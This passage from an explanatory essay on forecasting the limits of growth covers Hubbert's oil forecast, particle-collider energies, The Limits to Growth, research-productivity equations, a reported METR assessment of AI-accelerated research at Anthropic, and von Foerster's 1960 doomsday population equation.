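New-car sales, however, limit growth well before the total number of cars on the road does. A logistic curve with a 15-month doubling time adds 14% of the ceiling per year at its midpoint. If cars last 15 years, buyers replace only about 7% of them each year, so the electric share could not rise that fast even if every new car were electric. The estimate of 2031 therefore looks too early.

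The same calculation works for budgets. Suppose that spending on a technology is 0.1% of national income and triples every year. It passes 1% after ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 years and would pass 100% after 6.3 years. If national income grows by 3% a year, spending reaches 1% three weeks later. No country spends its whole income on one technology, so a forecaster can estimate the limit from the largest share that a country has spent on anything comparable. If that share is between 1% and 10%, the tripling can last between two and four years.

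Progress can continue after spending stops growing, but more slowly. If each dollar buys 40% more performance every year, performance grows 4.2-fold a year while spending triples annually, and 1.4-fold a year once spending is flat. Any trend that depends on rapidly rising spending, such as the growth of AI training compute, will slow when spending levels off unless costs begin to fall faster.

### Hubbert's forecast of US oil production

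In March 1956, Hubbert, who worked for Shell, presented the best-known forecast based on a resource's stock at an oil industry meeting in San Antonio. US oil production had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and more slowly since. Hubbert (1956) pointed out in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* that the country had taken 80 years to produce the first half of its oil to date and only 16 to produce the second.

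His method used a chart of yearly production against time, on which the area under the curve is the total amount of oil produced. The curve starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone. An estimate of all the oil the country will ever produce therefore fixes the area, and past production fixes the left-hand side of the curve, so only the rest of the curve remains to be drawn.

To set the area under the production curve, Hubbert started from another geologist's estimate of 110 billion barrels on land. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. Each grid rectangle on his chart stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles, and past production already accounted for two. Production was still rising, so the peak had not yet come, but it had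 to come soon because the remaining four rectangles also had to cover the long decline. Hubbert put the peak at about 1965.

He then tried 200 billion barrels, which added the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields to his estimate. The peak moved only to about 1970. Under the lower estimate, the remaining oil would have lasted 40 years at the 1955 rate of production, so dividing the remaining oil by current production can be a misleading guide to when production will start to fall.

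Others thought there was far more oil. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists a 1961 Senate committee estimate of 407 to 507 billion barrels, and one of up to 1,000 billion implied by a 1962 letter from Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. According to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, Hubbert and McKelvey were still arguing in the 1970s, when McKelvey was the Survey's director.

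US oil production peaked in November 1970, the date implied by Hubbert's higher estimate. His preferred estimate had put the peak five years too early. His forecast of the peak's height was less accurate. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares his forecast of 3 billion barrels a year with actual 1970 production of 3.5 billion (9.6 million barrels a day).

Production then fell for most of the next four decades, until drillers learned to extract oil from rock so dense that oil barely flows through it. They drill sideways along the layer of rock, then crack it by pumping in fluid at high pressure. These techniques raised US production to 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, above the 1970 record, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (EIA, 2019). In 2025 production was 13.7 million, more than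 40% above the 1970 level.

Hubbert stated that his ceiling of 150 billion barrels included only the oil that existing techniques could extract, about a third of the oil underground. He expected better techniques to soften the decline but correctly thought that none could arrive soon enough to delay the peak. He counted the oil in "oil shale" separately, at about 1,000 billion barrels. Producers must heat this rock to get oil from it, and despite the name, it is mostly not the source of the shale boom, which came from liquid oil trapped in dense rock.

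Hubbert's paper contained a smaller, earlier example of what happened later. In Illinois, where glacial deposits hide most of the rock, prospectors working from the surface had found most of the oil they could by about 1910, and production declined for decades. In 1937 prospectors began searching again with seismographs, and in 1940 production reached a second peak, considerably higher than the first. Hubbert allowed for repeated peaks in principle, but his curves for the whole country had only one peak.

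Price also changes the ceiling, and much faster. EIA (2026) forecast in January that US production would slip to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027, because it expected oil to sell for about $50 a barrel, while new wells in the main shale region needed just over $60 to cover their costs. Then fighting in the Middle East restricted exports. The US price averaged $84 through August, and EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in shale drilling to that price. By October, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) had raised the 2027 forecast to 14.3 million, although the geology had not changed.

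An estimate of a stock is therefore incomplete unless it states the price and extraction technique it assumes. A forecaster can calculate one date for the amount worth extracting now and another for everything in the ground. When growth is fast, the two dates will be close together. The dispute over oil's ceiling mattered because, at a doubling time of 8.7 years, the dates for 150 and 1,000 billion barrels are more than two decades apart.

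### Particle accelerators and the Livingston plot

Particle accelerators drive subatomic particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, plotted the energy of each new machine against the year it started. The best machines lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes Livingston's 1962 summary of the trend, a tenfold increase every six years. That is a doubling every 1.8 years, slightly faster than Moore's law.

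Livingston plotted beam energy, but physicists care about the energy available in the collision. Shiltsev (2012) explains in *High energy particle colliders* that a proton with an energy of 1,000 GeV (billion electronvolts) yields only about 43 GeV when it hits a stationary proton. Two such protons meeting head-on yield 2,000 GeV. Colliders use head-on collisions, and their collision energy rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s.

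Shiltsev (2023) lists past colliders in *Ultimate Colliders*. These are the ones that successively held the record, with the highest energy each has reached in TeV (thousands of GeV):

| Collider | Start | Collision energy (TeV) | Circumference (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting Storage Rings, CERN | 1971 | 0.063 | 0.9 |
| Proton–antiproton collider, CERN | 1981 | 0.91 | 6.9 |
| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987 | 1.96 | 6.3 |
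| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN | 2009 | 13.6 | 26.7 |

The collider energy record grew 8.6-fold per decade between 1971 and 1987, but only 2.4-fold per decade between 1987 and 2009. While CERN was preparing to build the LHC, Palmer and Gallardo wrote in *High Energy Colliders* that they expected it to open in 2005 and continue the long-run trend almost exactly. It opened four years late, well below full energy, and still has no higher-energy successor.

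Size is the simplest of the limits. Magnets bend the beam in a circular accelerator, and the beam's maximum energy in GeV is 0.3 times the magnetic field in teslas times the bending radius in metres. For the LHC that is 0.3 × 8.3 × 2,800, or about 7,000 GeV per beam. Raising the energy tenfold requires raising the product of field and radius tenfold. Enrico Fermi once imagined an accelerator encircling the Earth, and Shiltsev puts its collision energy at 2,900 TeV. Had the record energy kept growing tenfold per decade after the Tevatron, it would have reached that level around 2019. Magnets ten times as strong would have raised the limit tenfold and delayed reaching it by only ten years.

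Electrons reach a different limit much sooner. A charged particle radiates energy when its path bends, and the loss per turn rises as the fourth power of its energy. LEP, an electron–positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000, lost 22 megawatts this way at 105 GeV per beam. Doubling the energy in the same tunnel, with the same beam current, would have raised the loss to about 350 megawatts. The whole CERN site averages about 200 megawatts when the LHC is running. Ten times as much power would raise the beam energy by only 78%. A straight accelerator avoids the problem, but the beam passes through it only once, so reaching 1 TeV takes about 30 kilometres of today's superconducting equipment.

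Protons are almost 2,000 times heavier than electrons and radiate far less, so the main obstacle for proton machines has been money. Palmer and Gallardo calculate that the equivalent beam energy, the energy a beam would need to produce the same collisions with a stationary target, rose by a factor of 10¹² between 1930 and the LHC. They attribute a factor of a million to new ideas and another million to spending, which rose from a few thousand dollars per machine to a few billion. The ideas did lower the cost of energy. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) puts the cost per GeV of collision energy, in constant prices, at 60 million Swiss francs for a CERN machine of 1959 and 0.3 million for the LHC. But after a second millionfold increase in spending, one machine would cost far more than the world's yearly income.

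Forecasters could have anticipated this with a rough calculation. A millionfold rise over 75 years is a tenfold rise every 12 or 13 years. Someone who believed governments would eventually pay ten times the price of the LHC for a single machine should therefore have expected the growth in spending to last only about another 12 or 13 years.

Governments have stopped collider projects that were still within physical limits. Russia's 6 TeV project ended in 1991, and in 1993 the US Congress cancelled the 40 TeV Superconducting Super Collider after construction had begun. The LHC faced similar resistance, and *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) recounts that CERN shed about 800 permanent staff to help pay for it. A forecaster who considered only physical limits would have missed the limit on government support that ended the American project.

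In May 2026 CERN's governing council backed a 91-kilometre successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider. Feresin (2026) reports in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that its funding is not settled. The $19 billion price is nearly five times the world's annual spending on particle physics, which Shiltsev puts at about $4 billion. The ring would first hold an electron–positron collider with far lower energy than the LHC, and a 100 TeV proton collider might follow decades later.

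### The dispute over The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT, calculated how long the world economy's stocks of resources would last. Known chromium reserves of 775 million tonnes would last about 420 years at the current rate of use, but only 95 if use kept growing by 2.6% a year. With the same growth and five times the reserves, chromium would last 154 years. Known oil reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, 20 if use grew by 3.9% a year, and 50 with that growth and five times the reserves.

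The book based its main argument on World3, a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline of population and industry. They presented the model's runs as scenarios, not forecasts, but many readers took the reserve tables as predictions of when resources would run out.

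Economists responded to *The Limits to Growth* by arguing that scarcity changes behaviour. Julian Simon argued that as copper becomes scarce its price rises, so people look for more of it, recycle it, use less and eventually find a substitute. From the 1500s, Europeans worried about running short of timber for ships, until shipbuilders turned to iron and steel. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker told Congress in 1973 that the book's model was biased, because population, capital and pollution could grow exponentially in it while the technologies for coping with them could not. When critics at the University of Sussex made similar objections, Meadows and colleagues replied that these critics had offered no alternative model of how growth and resources interact.

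Meadows and colleagues were right that finding more of a resource does little to delay its exhaustion while use grows exponentially. Five times as much oil would add only 30 years. But the time-to-ceiling formula is much more sensitive to the growth rate, and the economists were closer to right about that rate. At 3.9% a year, oil use would have grown sevenfold in 50 years, but it has roughly doubled. Higher prices slowed the growth in use and made more oil worth extracting.

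Substitution works when another material can do the same job, as steel did for ships, but it helps less when the scarce thing is the capacity of the air or oceans to absorb waste. Kneese and Riker conceded this and named carbon dioxide as a possible long-term limit.

In 2008 Graham Turner compared the book's scenarios with three decades of data and found that the closest match was the standard run, which ends in collapse when resources become scarce. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in 2021 and found that two other scenarios matched better: one assumes twice the original stock of resources, and the other assumes rapid technological progress. Industrial output stops growing by about 2040 in both, but only the scenario with doubled resources ends in collapse, which is caused by pollution.

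These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scenarios differ clearly only around their peaks. The best match also changed between 2008 and 2021, which shows how easily the apparent limit can shift from resource shortage to pollution build-up.

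## Checking whether progress is getting harder

Bigger budgets produced about half of the growth in particle accelerators' beam energy, measured on a logarithmic scale. Many other trends also depend on rising effort. If each improvement takes more work than the last, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it, performance still grows at a steady exponential rate, and the growing difficulty shows up only in the budget. A forecaster therefore needs to chart effort as well as performance, and needs an equation that relates them.

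### Jones's growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation in 1995. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how much each researcher achieves.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 1/2.

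The exponent β (beta), which is above zero, sets how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily, but later ones take hours or days to catch.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. When L grows at rate n and A at rate g, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so

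g = λn/β

Steady growth in technology therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If that number stops growing, the level of technology eventually grows as time to the power 1/β, so with β = 1/2 it grows as the square of time. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

Suppose that performance doubles every two years while research effort doubles every ten, and that λ is 1. Then β is 0.2. The table shows performance after the growth of effort changes in year 0:

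| Year | Effort still doubles every 10 years | Effort doubles every 20 years | Effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 243 | 77 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 16,807 | 764 |

Halving the growth rate of effort eventually halves the growth rate of performance, so the doubling time rises from two years to four. The rise is slow, with the doubling time reaching 2.6 years after one decade and 3 years after two decades. If effort stops growing altogether, the doubling time reaches 3.4 years after one decade and 7.5 years after four decades, and it keeps rising. A forecaster who watched only performance could mistake the first years of either slowdown for noise, but the budget would clearly show the change in effort.

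### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) looked for this pattern by measuring research productivity, which they defined as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher pay would not count as extra effort. If ideas were not getting harder to find, research productivity would stay constant.

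The best-known result in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that research productivity behind Moore's law fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same percentage rate because research effort rose 18-fold. Effort doubled every 10.3 years, close to the first column of the table.

Crops showed a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising, but research into better seeds grew much faster than yields. Thorstad cites older figures from Alston and colleagues that also show diminishing returns. Farm research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, after inflation, while the growth of yields slowed by 15%. Yield growth per dollar of research therefore fell by almost half.

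Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in medicine by comparing the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications and clinical trials. Productivity for cancer research rose until about the mid-1980s and then fell, so returns can rise before they diminish. For the US economy, they estimated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

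### Disputes about the measure

Research productivity in this sense is measured in percentage gains, so every doubling counts as the same output. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, researchers became far more productive. The last doubling before 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as the first one after 1971, with 18 times the research effort. Both descriptions are correct, and Jones's equation covers them. A constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth if β is 0, and adds the same absolute amount each year if β is 1. The figures for Moore's law imply a β of about 0.2 when λ is 1, which is much closer to constant percentage growth.

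The 18-fold fall is large mainly because it covers more than 20 doublings, each of which took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Income per person, by contrast, doubles in 35 years at 2% growth a year, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling takes more than six times the effort of the previous one, which corresponds to a β of about 2.7.

Another objection is that economies keep creating new products. If researchers spread across more of them, total effort can rise while effort per product stays the same, and a figure for the whole economy will then exaggerate the decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual technologies. But ideas may be running out in old technologies while they are still plentiful in new ones, so the team also examined US companies, which can move into new products, and found that research productivity had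 fallen at most of them. Boeing and Hünermund's *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020) repeated the company analysis for Germany and China and found declines there too.

The number of researchers may also be a poor measure of research effort. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, so output per researcher falls even though ideas are no harder to find. In Jones's equation, this lowers λ and leaves β unchanged. The two cannot be separated using a steady trend, which gives only their ratio, β/λ = n/g. The ratio is enough for a long-run forecast, but not for predicting how quickly growth will respond to a change in effort.

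### Eroom's law

Research productivity has fallen especially sharply in drug discovery. Thorstad reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in 2012, when the number of drugs per billion dollars had been halving about every nine years.

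"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" lists causes other than a shortage of ideas. A new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones that already exist. Regulators had become more cautious, and companies had spent heavily on automated screening that turned out less useful than they hoped. A steady halving time can therefore have several causes, some of which can change quickly.

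The decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped around 2010, and the figure then rose somewhat. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) credits better evidence about which biological targets to pursue, a shift towards rare diseases, and more flexible regulators. The improvement recovered only a small part of what had been lost since the 1950s. It also partly reflects the shift towards rare diseases, since a drug for a rare disease counts as much as one for high blood pressure but helps fewer people. Still, extending the 60-year trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

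### AI systems as researchers

Unlike a new drug, a better AI system can help develop its successor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI that could handle the whole development process, from choosing research questions to testing new systems. The hypothesis is that such AI would quickly build better AI, which would build still better AI, in a runaway loop.

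Ord shows how to put this loop into Jones's equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power (compute), and let C be the compute devoted to AI research. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ. The next doubling is also harder, which slows it by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If the first takes a year:

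| λ | β | Exponent r | Second doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.15 years | 20 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, yet progress speeds up in the first row and fades in the last, because the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. If a trend is steady, we can estimate β/λ from it, and λ is larger if the technology grew faster than the research effort behind it. Transistor counts under Moore's law grew much faster than research effort, but US income per person did not. These results don't settle the question for AI, because transistor counts and incomes don't measure the ability to do research.

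A loop that would fade with constant compute can also continue if compute grows. In the last row, efficiency would eventually grow exponentially, at twice the growth rate of compute. A loop can speed up without reaching a singularity, as in Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A.

The equation assumes that AI does all the research and gets more efficient without getting more intelligent, so Ord treats it as something of a lower bound on what could happen. But it also ignores the compute researchers need to test their ideas and the time it takes to build and test each new system, so progress could be slower than the equation implies.

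### The case for strong diminishing returns

Thorstad uses the evidence on research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded human intelligence. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Research productivity falls in almost every field, and Thorstad sees no sign that AI is an exception. Thorstad adds that the growth in effort behind Moore's law cannot continue.

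This is good evidence that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ. For Moore's law, the same figures suggest that β is smaller than λ. Thorstad's argument about duration is stronger. An intelligence explosion would have to continue through many doublings, and a β estimated from the first few may not apply to the rest.

In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Keeping up the pace of AI progress took exponentially growing resources, and Naam saw no runaway acceleration. Naam still expected very rapid progress and said that better data could change the estimate. In March, Lambert (2026) had similarly argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a sudden takeoff.

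### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Six weeks later, on 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

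Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

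METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

The finding most relevant to β is harder to assess. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

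### How much extra research the speed-up implies

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

AI capabilities depend on both training compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, and software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

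Better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress rises as the square root of labour (λ = 1/2). Labour must then have increased by a factor of 4 to 9. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is a factor of about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its question framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

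### Other explanations for the speed-up

Trends at different companies suggest another cause for the recent speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began training models by trial and error to reason step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the recent speed-up may be the same gain arriving later.

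Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) strengthens this objection. The report found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI systems doing the research.

A single unusually good model can also make a trend look steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit well with a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Todd had earlier suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR's finding about compute is evidence against that being the full explanation, and a jump alone does not fit the data. But dprkay's version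 leaves less acceleration for AI researchers to explain.

The main dispute is therefore over METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. The reasons for that estimate are redacted, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted METR's estimates and made its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

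They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
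| Recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method relies on runs that had a very low probability in the model, and it gives a later date when those runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The second method is more robust in one respect, because it does not assume that λ is larger than β. Its forecast could still hold even if Naam is right about a runaway loop, provided the recent pace lasts.

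A doubled pace might not last, even if AI caused all of it. Suppose λ is 1/2, human research labour doubles every year, and AI then multiplies total research labour by four, once. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, but easy ideas also run out faster, so the rate falls to 1.55 times the old one after a year, 1.33 after two and 1.14 after four. To keep progress at twice the old rate, research labour would have to grow twice as fast permanently.

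All the first-year values in this example lie within METR's confidence interval, so one year of data cannot distinguish a fading boost from a self-sustaining loop. Another year or two of data could, if Anthropic continues to share its results. A one-time boost would fade, while a late gain from reasoning training would probably leave progress at a steady, higher rate, as it did at OpenAI. A loop with λ larger than β would speed up progress further.

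## Limits on how fast a technology can reproduce

When AI systems build better AI systems, progress can slow because ideas get harder to find. The time needed to build each generation also limits how fast the systems can improve. The same limit applies to anything that grows by making more of itself, such as a herd of cattle or a fleet of solar panels, no matter how much room it has left to grow.

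A ceiling bends an exponential into an S-curve, but a limit on growth rate does not affect a slow exponential. A trend that grows by 5% a year, for example, never comes near a limit of 50%. The limit matters most for trends that grow faster than exponentially. Their percentage growth keeps rising until it reaches the limit, and after that they can grow no faster than exponentially.

### Growth per round and generation time

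Suppose that each round multiplies a quantity by R and takes a time T, the generation time. The doubling time is then

D = T/log₂R

A process that doubles every second and one that quadruples every two seconds have the same doubling time. Growth is fastest when R is as large and T is as short as the process allows.

For people, both numbers have biological limits. If every woman had eight children who survived to adulthood, four daughters would replace each mother. If mothers were 28 on average when their daughters were born, the population would quadruple every 28 years, or double every 14, which is growth of about 5% a year. That is roughly the fastest growth a human population could sustain.

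The equations in earlier sections treat growth as smooth, though it happens in rounds. This is harmless when the rounds are short. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps that are often too brief to hear. When rounds take months or years, as they do for AI models and people, a smooth equation can be very inaccurate.

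### The population equation of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation for the number of people in the world:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero, and the population becomes infinite, in mid-November 2026. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November.

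Von Foerster and his colleagues started from the usual view that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. But people can talk and cooperate, so the researchers suggested that a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive. The growth rate would then rise with population size instead of falling. They tested this on 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the typical error was about 7%.

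The equation implies a percentage growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the rate was 1.5% a year. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the next was due in about 1994 and the one after in about 2010.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also worked out how early someone could have predicted the date. With the equation and the population figures of the time, Charlemagne could have got within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The equation also gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so its validity is limited in the past as well as the future.

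Nobody should have taken the exact day seriously, because the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the date a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

### How people and technology speed each other up

Cooperation is a vague reason for the growth rate to rise with population. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, describes a more exact one, from a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. It has two equations:

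dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here T is the level of technology (not the generation time), and a, b and c are constants. The first equation is logistic growth with a ceiling of bT, the number of people the technology can support. In the second, technology grows in proportion to both its present level, because inventions build on one another, and the number of people, because more people have more ideas.

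Neither equation is hyperbolic in N when T is fixed. With T fixed, the population would level off at bT. With N fixed, technology would grow exponentially. Together they behave differently. Suppose the population stays at a constant fraction of the ceiling. It must then grow at the same percentage rate as technology, which is cN, so

dN/dt = cN²

This is the hyperbolic equation with r = 2. The first equation also holds if the constant fraction is a/(a + c). People fill most of the available room, their inventions make more room, and a larger population makes the next inventions sooner. In the 1960 fit, each extra billion people added about half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate.

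According to Heylighen, the model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. This fit is limited evidence for the model, because almost any steeply rising curve can match most of the variation in a steeply rising series. The economist Michael Kremer provided better support in 1993, when he found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size over the last million years, as the derivation requires.

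### The record since 1960

The table compares the equation with the number of people who were actually alive:

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |
| January 2026 | 205 | over 8 | 114% |

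For more than thirty years the real population was larger than predicted. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The prediction then overtook the real population, and by 2020 it was more than three times the real figure. On 13 November 2026 there were a little over 8 billion people.

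World population growth fell below the rate predicted by the equation in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before the total fell below its predicted level. The growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now less than 1%. The equation requires the rate to keep rising, so a sustained fall contradicts it even while the total is still ahead of the forecast. For any faster-than-exponential trend, it therefore helps to plot the growth rate as well as the level.

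Population growth slowed because people were having fewer children, not because they had run out of food or space. In Mexico, a woman could expect to have about seven children in 1970, around two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. By 2026 the world had probably dropped below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself, for the first time in history, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). The world's population is still rising because the generations now of childbearing age are large.

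In Korotayev's model, better technology always leads to more people. But while technology kept raising the number of people the world could support, the population stopped rising to match that number. Heylighen suggests this happened because, as life became safer, parents did better to invest in the health and education of a few children than to have many.

The biological limit would have made the equation fail anyway, though decades later than it actually did. At 5% a year, the fastest rate in the example above, a population can keep up with the equation only until about 2007. After that, even eight surviving children per woman would not have been enough. So a forecaster in 1960 could have known, without foreseeing any change in family size, that the equation would fail no later than about twenty years before its singularity. The calculation needs only the equation's growth rate and a rough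 idea of how fast people can reproduce.

Cohen's criticism that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children applies to the equation, but not entirely to the 1960 paper, which pointed out that a stable population would need families of just over two children and mentioned taxes and laws as ways to achieve this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity and was making a case for population control of this kind. In most countries, families became smaller without compulsion.

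### Fitting the curve again

When a predicted singularity fails to arrive, a forecaster can always refit the curve and get a later date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fitted a hyperbola to world population from the year 1000 to 2020, which moved the date to 2084, plus or minus about seven months.

The new date is 57 years later than the old one, about ten times the margin of error stated in 1960. Such margins measure how far the data scatter around the chosen curve. They leave out the larger uncertainty about whether that curve is right.

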